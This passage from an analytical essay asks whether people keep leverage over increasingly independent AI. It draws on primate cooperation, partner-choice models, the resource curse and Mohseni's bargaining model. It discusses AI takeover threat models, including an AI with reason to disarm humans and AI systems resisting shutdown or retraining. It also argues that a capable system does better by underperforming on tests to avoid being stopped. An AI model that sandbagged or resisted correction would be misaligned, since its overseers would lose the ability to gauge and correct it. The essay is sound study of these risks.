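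The forager band is a problem for this argument, because its members could kill any one of their number if enough of them agreed. If the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody in the band was free, and neither is anyone today whose neighbours could together overpower him. Sparrow could reply that band members shared norms, and that an accused man could defend himself, find allies or leave. But these protections only made arbitrary killing unlikely, and reliably good dispositions in an AI system might make mistreatment just as unlikely.

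This reply weakens the claim that unchecked power always destroys freedom, but the two situations still differ. A forager helped enforce the norms that protected him, since he could join the others in punishing offenders. People who depended on an AI system's goodwill would have no such part in deciding how it treated them. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept this. If they later regretted it, they would need the system's permission to change the arrangement.

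## How dependence restrains a stronger partner

People who cannot punish a stronger partner may still be able to restrain it without a fight by refusing to help it. A man who could beat anyone in camp will still eat badly if he can't bring down large game alone and nobody will hunt with him. An AI system is vulnerable in the same way for as long as it needs people to build and repair its machines.

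### A stake in the partner's welfare

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that human cooperation began with this sort of need. Under their interdependence hypothesis, early humans had to work together for food, first to drive other animals off large carcasses and later to hunt. They compare this to the stag hunt, a game in which each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or give up the hare and help catch a stag. A stag feeds both better, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by letting down a partner who turns up, so each hunter only has to be confident that the other will come.

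Once people need partners, they also need those partners to stay alive and well. Tomasello and colleagues borrow a rule from the biologist Gilbert Roberts, which says that natural selection favours helping a partner when:

sB > C

As in Hamilton's rule, B is the partner's gain and C is the helper's loss, but s replaces kinship with the helper's stake, which is how much the helper's own reproduction depends on the partner's welfare. If a partner's survival would eventually bring a hunter 1.3 extra children, saving her is worth the loss of 1.2. Strength is not part of the rule, so a powerful man has the same reason as anyone else to rescue a weak partner he can't hunt without. *Cooperating to show that you care* points out that the partner need only go on doing what she would do anyway, so she doesn't have to return the favour.

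Having a stake in the weak gives the strong a reason to keep them alive, but not to share fairly with them. The strong have a reason to share fairly only if the weak can refuse to cooperate. In an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues describe, pairs of chimpanzees could reach food on a platform only if both pulled on a rope together. They often succeeded when each had its own pile of food in front of it. When all the food was in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, the subordinate lost interest in pulling, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Three-year-old children given a similar task cooperated readily in both versions.

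The dominant chimpanzees lost food by being greedy, but this did not make them share. When a weaker partner stops cooperating, the stronger one's behaviour changes only if he learns from the loss or natural selection acts on it over many generations. The weaker partner must also be able to get by without cooperating. Wrangham's despot lives like a male lion on what others catch, and those others might stop working, as the weaker chimpanzees did. But lionesses have to hunt to eat at all, so they keep hunting even though a male takes much of the meat.

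Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative, and the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes criticizes its central comparison in a published comment. She observes that a chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey risks very little, because the figs will still be there. She adds that some living foragers in the dry African tropics hunt big game alone. Tomasello and colleagues attribute this to modern projectile weapons, which let one person do what once took several. Hawkes prefers to start from cooperative breeding, under which infants who were good at winning over helpers were more likely to survive.

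Both theories start from dependence, and there is some evidence from other primates that dependence is linked to tolerance. Marmosets are small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* reports that wild marmosets, which depend on one another more than captive ones do, are more tolerant of one another. The comparison cannot show whether child care or foraging mattered more in humans.

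### Leaving a bad partner

A weak individual loses little by refusing a bad offer if a better partner is easy to find. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André modelled a population of strong and weak individuals who meet in pairs to divide a benefit. In the version that most favours the strong, the stronger member of a mixed pair always proposes the division, and the weaker one can only accept it or look for someone else. When finding a new partner took about a hundredth as long as a typical partnership lasted, strong individuals evolved to offer the weak close to half. When it took a hundred times as long, they offered very little.

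The reason is easiest to see if half the population is weak. Two weak partners get half the benefit each on average. Let G be what a weak individual can expect from the next partner, and δ the fraction of G that remains after the delay of finding one. A strong partner has to offer δG, because the weak individual would refuse anything less, and has no reason to offer more. The next partner is equally likely to be weak or strong, so:

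G = ½ × ½ + ½ × δG

Solving this gives an offer of δ/(4 − 2δ). The strong have to offer 41 percent if the delay wastes 10 percent of the benefit, but only 17 percent if it wastes half. In the simulations, offers stayed close to equal even when only 5 percent of the population was weak, as long as searching was easy.

The result depends on two weak partners producing as much as a weak and a strong one. If they could produce only a fifth as much, by the same arithmetic each would get only a tenth of what a mixed pair produces, even if finding each other took no time or effort. Debove and colleagues also assume that the strong cannot stop the weak from meeting one another, and they concede that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to deal with them. They expect such guarding to be rare, because a bully who spent his time watching everyone else would have little left for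 productive work.

*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger players more opportunity to use violence. In each round of the simulation, every player visits one other player, and each of the two chooses to be aggressive (a "hawk") or to give way (a "dove"). Two doves get 0.6 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove 0.4. When two hawks fight, the higher-ranked one gets f and the other gets nothing, so f measures how much strength is worth.

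If strength is worth little, the players learn a convention that avoids fights. For instance, the host gives way to the visitor, and takes the larger share when it is his turn to visit. Since each player makes one visit per round and receives one on average, everyone earns about 1.4, compared with 1.2 if they all always played dove.

Once f reaches 0.4, the top-ranked player has a reason to break the convention, because aggression is at least as good for him as giving way, whatever the other player does. He always does better as a hawk against a dove, and against another hawk he gets f by fighting and 0.4 by giving way. When 20 players met at random, the convention at first survived among the others. As f rose, more of the high-ranking players became bullies, and at about 0.7 the convention collapsed, leaving the top half of the population always aggressive and the bottom half always giving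 way.

Letting the players learn whom to visit prevented this collapse. The top player still became a bully at f = 0.4, but the others stopped visiting him, and most of them kept to the convention even at the highest values of f. At most about 20 percent of the players became full-time bullies. Low-ranking players ended up richer than high-ranking ones because so many others chose to visit them.

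In another version, rank depended on accumulated earnings. A bully lost visitors, became poorer and sank in rank. He then learned to cooperate again, his visitors came back, and he rose until he could bully once more. Every player spent about the same time at each rank, so long-run inequality disappeared.

Players can stop visiting these bullies, but they can't turn them away as visitors. An isolated bully therefore still takes 1 from somebody in every round. The others average about 1.4 if they keep to the convention, so he is poorer than they are but no less of a nuisance. The payoffs are also mild, since even a victim who gives way keeps 0.4, and nobody is killed or driven from home. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that bullies are a greater problem where people cannot change partners. Their model is good evidence that the weak do not always need a coalition, but it applies only where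 they can leave and have somewhere to go.

People seem willing to give up a rich partner for a fair one. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) found that most participants preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth could change. But free choice of partners can also hurt the weak. According to *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, people with more money or skill may team up with one another and leave out those who have little to offer.

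Having many possible partners makes it easier to leave a bad one, but it can also reduce how much each individual matters to its good partners. Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, simulated animals that share food with friends, as vampire bats do. Generous helping evolved when each animal regularly mixed with only a few others, and almost disappeared in undivided groups of 24. In large groups, the animals were quick to start new friendships and evolved to give less to each friend.

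### Unequal partners in other species

Soybeans and other legumes can withhold resources from bacteria that don't help them. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in root nodules and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy they could otherwise spend on reproducing, and the plant cannot reliably keep idle strains out. Researchers replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen production to about 1 percent of normal. The bacteria in these nodules reproduced about half as much as those in normal air. Within 48 hours the idle nodules had also become less permeable to oxygen, which suggests that the plant was cutting off their supply. Because this happens nodule by nodule, a plant can starve one group of bacteria while feeding the rest.

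Later evidence is mixed. According to *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, several studies found that mutant bacteria unable to supply nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less. But *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* found that another legume changed how it distributed carbon to unproductive nodules and activated its defences against them. Some legumes probably restrain their bacteria better than others.

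On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer to eat the client's mucus, which harms the client. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* explains that a bitten client typically swims away if it has access to several cleaners, but usually chases the cleaner if only one is nearby. Dependence does not fully explain how the cleaners behave, though. *The interplay between satiation and temptation* reports that when the temptation was low, well-fed cleaners cheated less than hungry ones, although they needed their clients less, but when it was high they cheated anyway.

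Our cells contain a partnership between unequals that has lasted more than a billion years. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, and more than 95 percent of mitochondrial proteins are now made outside the mitochondrion and imported, according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*. The host therefore has almost complete control over its mitochondria, but in nearly every species it can't live without them.

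The exception is a group of microbes that live in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen. In such places mitochondria often shrink and lose many of their functions. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports that the only biosynthetic function shared by all the reduced mitochondria studied so far was assembling iron-sulphur clusters, which many proteins need. One gut microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, has no mitochondrion, but it has genes, apparently of bacterial origin, for making these clusters in another way. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss in three related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

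The host seems to have gained another source of Fe–S clusters before it lost its mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* points out that a close relative has the bacterial genes for making the clusters and still keeps a reduced mitochondrion. The loss can be explained without conflict between host and mitochondrion, because once the host had another source of the clusters, natural selection no longer preserved the mitochondrion for making them. The relative shows that a partner can also survive long after a substitute appears, perhaps because it still does something else.

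Mohseni compares this case with American working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work. Farmers had fed and stabled their horses because a starving horse can't pull a plough. When the work ended, they bred fewer foals and sold many of the animals for slaughter. The number later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding. A horse's safety had depended on its owner needing it, and the horse could do nothing to prolong that need.

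### Rulers and their subjects

Human subjects can do more than horses can to exploit a ruler's dependence on them. No king can guard his frontiers or collect his taxes alone. In the Roman historian Livy's account, which may be partly legend, indebted commoners who were called up to fight in 494 BC instead left Rome and camped on a hill. The nobles needed soldiers, so they let the commoners elect officials called tribunes to protect commoners. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon it because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Its members refused to discuss funding until they had discussed their grievances.

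If rulers behave better because they need their subjects, rulers who can live on oil revenue should behave worse. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income and several other factors. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less chance of getting one. This is part of what social scientists call the resource curse.

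Comparing countries can mislead, because oil-rich states differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. In data from after the nationalisations, they found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy.

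This reply fits the argument about dependence well, because oil does not free a ruler from depending on taxpayers until he controls the revenue. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing line after seeing the earlier results, and much else changed in the 1970s. Oil also seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down democracies. Norway, for example, had long been a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one since.

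Subjects keep some power even when oil funds the state. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and other benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he still needed soldiers and police who would obey him, and he had reason to fear a revolt.

### Being hard to replace

Dependence restrains a stronger partner only if the weaker one can withhold what the stronger one needs, and the stronger one cannot easily get it elsewhere. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and both economies would stop without them. Yet migrant labourers there have no vote and often work in harsh conditions, because employers can send home any worker who complains and hire another.

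Mohseni proves more generally that if a buyer can get something from any of several identical groups, competition between them drives each group's reward down to what it would get with no deal, however badly the buyer needs the thing. The groups can avoid this only by controlling the supply jointly, as workers do when they unionize and strike. So even leverage that involves no fighting may require a coalition.

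Competition between suppliers has a similar effect among monkeys. *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers* (Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. The researchers set up a food container that only one low-ranking female in each group could open. The other monkeys began to groom her more, relative to how much she groomed them. When the researchers added a second container that another low-ranking female could open, the first female lost part of what she had gained, even though neither female had become stronger or weaker.

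Scarcity can also improve people's position without any effort on their part. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. The survivors were much harder to replace, and their wages rose. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but landlords competed for workers and many quietly paid more.

But scarcity also gives the strong a reason to stop people from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that free workers do well where land is plentiful and labour is scarce, unless landowners can get the government to bind the workers to the land. His example was Russia, where peasants could once move to a better landlord or to empty land on the frontier. The law code of 1649 bound them to their landlords' estates and let landlords reclaim runaways no matter how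 long ago they had fled.

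## What happens to human bargaining power as AI needs people less

Russian landlords responded to a shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land, whereas AI developers are making workers replaceable. As workers become easier to replace, people would have less and less leverage from withholding their labor. Some economists and legal scholars still expect trade to keep people well off, even if AI systems do everything better than people can.

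### Why trade might continue

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases this hope on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up least. Suppose an hour of computer time can produce $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of advice in an hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. This stays true however capable the AI becomes, as long as computing power is scarce and people don't use it up.

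People can live without computer chips, but they need energy and land. Smith concedes that if developers could turn extra energy directly into extra AI, they might find it profitable to starve people to do so. In his introduction to a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of what they earn now. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that there may be fewer jobs than people who want them. Mohseni cites the economist Pascual Restrepo's finding that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If $500 of computing could do a year of someone's work, no employer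 would pay that person much more than $500 a year. Smith is therefore betting that computing will stay expensive, because AI will make society richer and a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for computing.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people remain indispensable when machines complement them, and so keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. This is a reason to build such machines, but developers may find it more profitable to build machines that replace people.

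### Law and rights

Robin Hanson, also an economist, puts his hope in law. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares life among far more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or want their labour, as long as the locals respect their property. Humans could live on income from what they own, and robots would respect that ownership because they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. He argues similarly in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run among systems indifferent to their existence.

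*Might law save us from uncaring AI* sets out the obvious objection that creatures able to take people's property would do so whenever it was worth more than the resources needed to take it plus anything its owners might produce with it. Hanson's defenders can reply that robots who robbed humans would make other robots afraid of being next. That fear would restrain robots only if they saw humans as owners like themselves. For centuries, slave traders enforced debts and contracts against one another in courts that treated the people they sold as property.

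Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for deliberately changing the law. Companies now own their AI systems and can switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from theirs. A capable system with such goals therefore has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AI attack each other, each side gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

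Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts can enforce the sale of a vaccine formula for computing time, though they could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If each sale is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 sales both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private, since any of these could upset the balance.

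There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups that still had reason to deal with each other, so they don't show what happens when one side stops needing the other.

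That case is a serious problem for the model. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more sales. This is true only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is again the better choice. The value of each sale could shrink because the AI cares less about the distant future, because it fears that people will take its rights away, or because it needs people less each year.

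Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal to give AI systems rights would fail with an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, or that already had everything it needed. They argue that rights would do no harm in that case, and would help with moderately powerful systems because conflict with those is practically certain otherwise. Their case depends heavily on conflict being that likely. If developers could train or control a moderately powerful system without giving it rights, letting it accumulate property might help it become one that needs nobody. Smith says he would worry if AI owned its own computers, since his argument assumes that people own the AI and receive the profits.

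### Being left alone

A more modest hope is that an AI with no use for people would ignore them. In a discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less important. Few of us plan around hunter-gatherers, because they control nothing we want, but we might have reason to fight them if they ran the world's major governments.

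Barnett considers the objection that people often harm wild animals without meaning to, by clearing the forests where they live. He thinks humans would fare better because they can negotiate and might enhance their own minds to keep up. AI systems might also protect less capable agents in general, since a newer system could one day outclass each of them. People have a similar interest in protecting disabled people, because they may become disabled themselves. The argument about AI systems has the same weakness, because systems that could tell humans apart from older AI systems could protect only the older systems.

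Some doubt that people could keep trading with a far more capable AI, since people don't trade with ants. One reply is that ants could do useful things for us, such as cleaning floors or staying out of kitchens, and we would gladly give them sugar in return if we could explain the deal. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so on this view the comparison fails.

Comparing people to ants exaggerates how hard it would be for them to communicate with AI, but trade requires more than communication. A worker also has to understand the job, remember the agreement and keep to it, and an AI might prefer a machine to a human who had even a small chance of sabotaging the work. Nor does being useful guarantee good terms, or any bargaining at all. Beekeepers need bees, yet they take the honey, leave syrup in its place and replace queens that don't suit them. And if ants offered to leave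 a house for slightly less than an exterminator charges, the owner would probably call it extortion and pay the exterminator.

### A deal can be better than war and worse than before

Salib and Goldstein use a simple example to show why rivals might prefer a deal to a war. If war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better with an even split. But the same reasoning can leave a weak side with very little. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, humans could expect about 5 percent from fighting and the AI about 94, so both would do better with a deal that gave humans 5.5 percent. A critic of Barnett's took this reasoning to its limit, suggesting that the last bargain might be for people not to resist and for the AI to let them die painlessly.

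In Mohseni's model, a party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if bargaining fails, and its no-interaction baseline is what it would have had if the two parties had never met. Bargaining protects only the disagreement point. Since a strong AI could damage people or take things from them, their disagreement point may be far below their no-interaction baseline, which is the life they had before AI.

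In the model, humans get a share x of all resources and the AI keeps the rest. Human welfare is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans (s = 10), they can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources. The share they need to match their old welfare is h.

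The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce with all the resources and no human help. An AI of capability κ produces κ(1 − x) if it gives humans a share x that keeps them working, and κθ if it does without them. If it doesn't care about humans, it gains from a deal only when:

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

Humans are better off than before only if x is greater than h, so an exchange can benefit both sides only if h is less than 1 − θ. The share that keeps people working must also be less than 1 − θ. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI will give up the same share of resources as a less capable one if both would lose the same fraction of their output without people.

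People may also be able to hurt the AI if bargaining fails. If they can cost it a fraction γ of its potential output, it will give up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown. So an uncaring AI leaves humans above their baseline only if its dependence on them and the cost they can impose together exceed the share they need:

(1 − θ) + γ > h

Suppose humans need 10 percent of output to stay as well off as they were. An AI that is half independent of them would give as much as 50 percent, which is more than enough. An AI that is 95 percent independent would give at most 5 percent, so trade alone would no longer be enough. If people could also destroy 8 percent of its output, the limit would rise to 13 percent, which is enough again. But if the AI then became ten times as capable while people could still do only the same amount of damage, that damage would shrink to 0.8 percent of its output and the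 limit would fall to 5.8 percent. Even before that, the AI would have been better off if humans had never existed, so it would have had good reason to look for ways to disarm them.

If people have a comparative advantage, they add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but their share of resources could still be small. At 99 percent independence (θ = 0.99), the AI would give them at most 1 percent of resources for their contribution. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise the human share to 1 − θ, but no further.

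Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only enough to keep them working, or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more. If 5 percent of resources keeps them working and a breakdown would cost them half of their old welfare, their welfare falls from 0.63 before AI to about 0.39. This can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 percent of them, but humans ended up above their baseline in only 37 percent if the AI didn't care about them. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but the gap between them shows how much bargaining power matters.

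### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, only its own concern for them can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni measures this concern by α, the weight the AI puts on human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. Leaving humans the share h means giving up κh of its own output in return for 0.63 of human welfare. It gains from this only if:

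α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κh, or α > κh / (κh + 0.63)

The table shows this minimum under two assumptions about human productivity. In the middle column, AI makes resources only ten times as productive when people use them. In the right-hand column, human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, so people need only a thousandth of all resources when that capability is 1,000.

| AI capability (κ) | Minimum α if s stays at 10 | Minimum α if s grows with κ |
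|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If the AI had all the bargaining power, the constant figure in the right-hand column would be 0.73. Either way, the requirement approaches perfect alignment only if the AI's use for resources outgrows people's. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. It holds that as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI increases without limit relative to its value to humans who have just enough to match their old welfare.

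The premise is plausible only for some goals. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it could always use another computer. An AI that wanted only to finish the jobs people gave it would run out of uses for extra resources. Mohseni argues that technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point, which is a good reason to doubt that the right-hand column could hold forever. But the premise also requires an open-ended goal, and nobody knows whether training will produce one. In runs where the AI was highly independent and strong and conflict would hurt people badly, the typical requirement was 0.98 if goals were open-ended and 0.51 if they were not. The exact figures depend on the units in which the model measures human and AI welfare, so nobody could test whether a real system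 scores 0.94.

Mohseni accepts Barnett's point to some extent. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, they would keep their old standard of living even though it neither needed them nor cared about them. But it could hurt them without attacking anyone, simply by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni also agrees that people who only want to consume would be cheap to satisfy. People who want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, because each correction may interfere with its goal. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people who value control in this way are better off than before only if:

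α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Here ρ is the chance that people use their control to correct the AI, g is how far the AI is achieving its goal, and c is how much people value control compared with consumption. If g is 1 and c is 0.2, α must be at least 0.71 when ρ is 0.5, and at least 0.82 when ρ is 0.9. The more effectively people can correct an AI, the more it has to care about them to let them do it.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

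People could protect themselves by making a long-term bargain now, while AI still depends on them. But an AI that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Because people can foresee this, they may stop developing it even when both sides would gain from continuing on terms the AI could keep.

Mohseni works through an example with two periods, in which people can stop the AI after the first. If the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stop it wastefully in 65 percent of the possible later situations. If it cares a fair amount, with an α of 0.8, they do so in 86 percent, because it gives them a good deal in the first period, so they have more to lose. Wasteful stops become rarer only when the AI is very well aligned, and disappear at an α of 0.998. A partly trustworthy AI may therefore cause more deadlock than one that nobody trusts.

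Stopping in time also requires people to know how capable the AI is. If they would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system does better by performing badly on tests, as long as hiding its ability is easy and highly capable systems are not too common. This also applies to an aligned system that values being allowed to continue, so catching a system hiding its ability would not by itself show that it was hostile.

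### Which people would keep their leverage

Humanity does not bargain as one party, and suppliers who are easy to replace, including most workers, gain no bargaining power from being needed. A data centre may need electricians, for example, but its operator can replace any one of them.

People who control something irreplaceable are in a very different position. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI cares about no one, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 percent independent. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI's care for them (α) must be at least 0.81 when it is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90 percent independent. The gap comes mostly from Mohseni's assumptions that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and would suffer more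 in a conflict. With the elite's advantages, ordinary people would also need no care from a half-independent AI. Both assumptions seem realistic, since people who are easy to replace bargain badly and the rich can usually protect themselves better.

If AI remains a tool, people will be bargaining with whoever controls it. Mohseni notes that α then measures how much those controllers care about everyone else. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they ran on human labour and thought. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed staff and customers. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if AI always follows orders.

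Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title refers to the resource curse. A state that gets its income from AI would need its citizens' work as little as an oil state needs their taxes. Oil states still need obedient soldiers and police, but AI systems could eventually do that work too. However, oil seems to be less of a threat to established democracies, so people who still have votes when AI arrives may be able to use them, in place of their labour, as leverage to keep a share of what AI produces.

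### How far AI still depends on people

Mohseni assumes that AI's independence from people grows with its capability, but so far capability has grown much faster than independence. According to Salib and Goldstein, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos still ran on chips that people designed, made, installed and supplied with power. Salib and Goldstein think people are still better at handling physical objects, but they don't expect this advantage to last very long.

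AI depends on people particularly strongly for its supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona by about a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he concludes that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. This supports his hope, but the limits include skilled labour and precision engineering, which AI may learn to provide.

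Energy can also limit AI, at least for a while. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because too few buildings had power. Smith, like Salib and Goldstein, treats an energy limit as the dangerous case because people need energy too. But data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, so they are still far from competing with people for the energy they need to survive.

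Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, although machines had taken over a great deal of work in between. Economists such as Acemoglu and Restrepo have described how new tasks can replace those lost to automation, and if this continued, AI might never become fully independent of people. But the machines of that period could not also learn the new tasks. An AI that could learn them would break the pattern, and past wages are poor evidence about whether that will happen.

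Even while AI depends on chips, that dependence gives most people little power. ASML and TSMC together employ well under 200,000 of the world's eight billion people, and the governments that regulate these companies have far more say over their sales than the staff do. Using this power also encourages others to escape it. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and China has responded by spending heavily on making its own. An AI system, or a company that ran one, would have the same reason to replace any supplier that threatened to cut it off.

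## Whether many comparable AI systems would police one another

When people can no longer punish an AI system or withhold anything it needs, other AI systems might still be able to restrain it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls this arrangement an AI Leviathan and models it on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rest of a forager band could restrain even its strongest member. Many AI systems with different goals could similarly combine against any one that tried to seize too much power. Hendrycks wants humans to help them, and he wants the technical means in place early because unsafe designs are hard to remove later. The internet, for example, began as an academic tool with little security, and decades of patches have not made up for that.

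The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* bases a similar hope on the United States Constitution, which set institutions against one another so that nobody had to trust any of them completely. An AI system that is one small player among many has a reason to uphold the rules that let it trade with all the others. This idea is attractive because developers would not have to get any single system's goals exactly right.

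The proposal claims that AI systems would enforce norms on one another and that those norms would protect people. But the systems could keep order among themselves and still treat people badly, as slave traders did while honouring their contracts with each other.

### How evenly matched the systems would have to be

Hendrycks says that a Leviathan is useless if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and he worries that power often becomes very concentrated. Suppose power adds up, and the second-strongest system has half the power of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. The second, third and fourth together can outmatch the strongest (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08). But if the others have only a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on of the strongest system's power, their combined power never reaches 65 percent of it, however many there are.

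In late 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close in capability, but capability is only part of a model's power. A slightly weaker model that runs on ten times as many chips, or controls a country's weapons, could be far more powerful than the most capable one. The balance could also change much faster than it could among foragers, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead before the others noticed.

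An evenly matched group still needs some way to hurt an offender. Spears and poisoned arrows let weak foragers kill strong ones, but Hendrycks doubts that anything comparable would work against AI systems with few vulnerabilities.

### Whether AI agents punish one another

In experiments with people, contributions to a shared fund usually rise when players can pay to fine each other. Researchers have run the same kind of game with language models and found very different results.

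*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in a game that groups of seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between joining a group whose members could reward or punish one another and joining one without sanctions. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. None of the models punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o never punished at all. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B still contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, so they hardly needed punishment. Some models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length contributed much less. Agents running o1-mini contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 percent of their choices. These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

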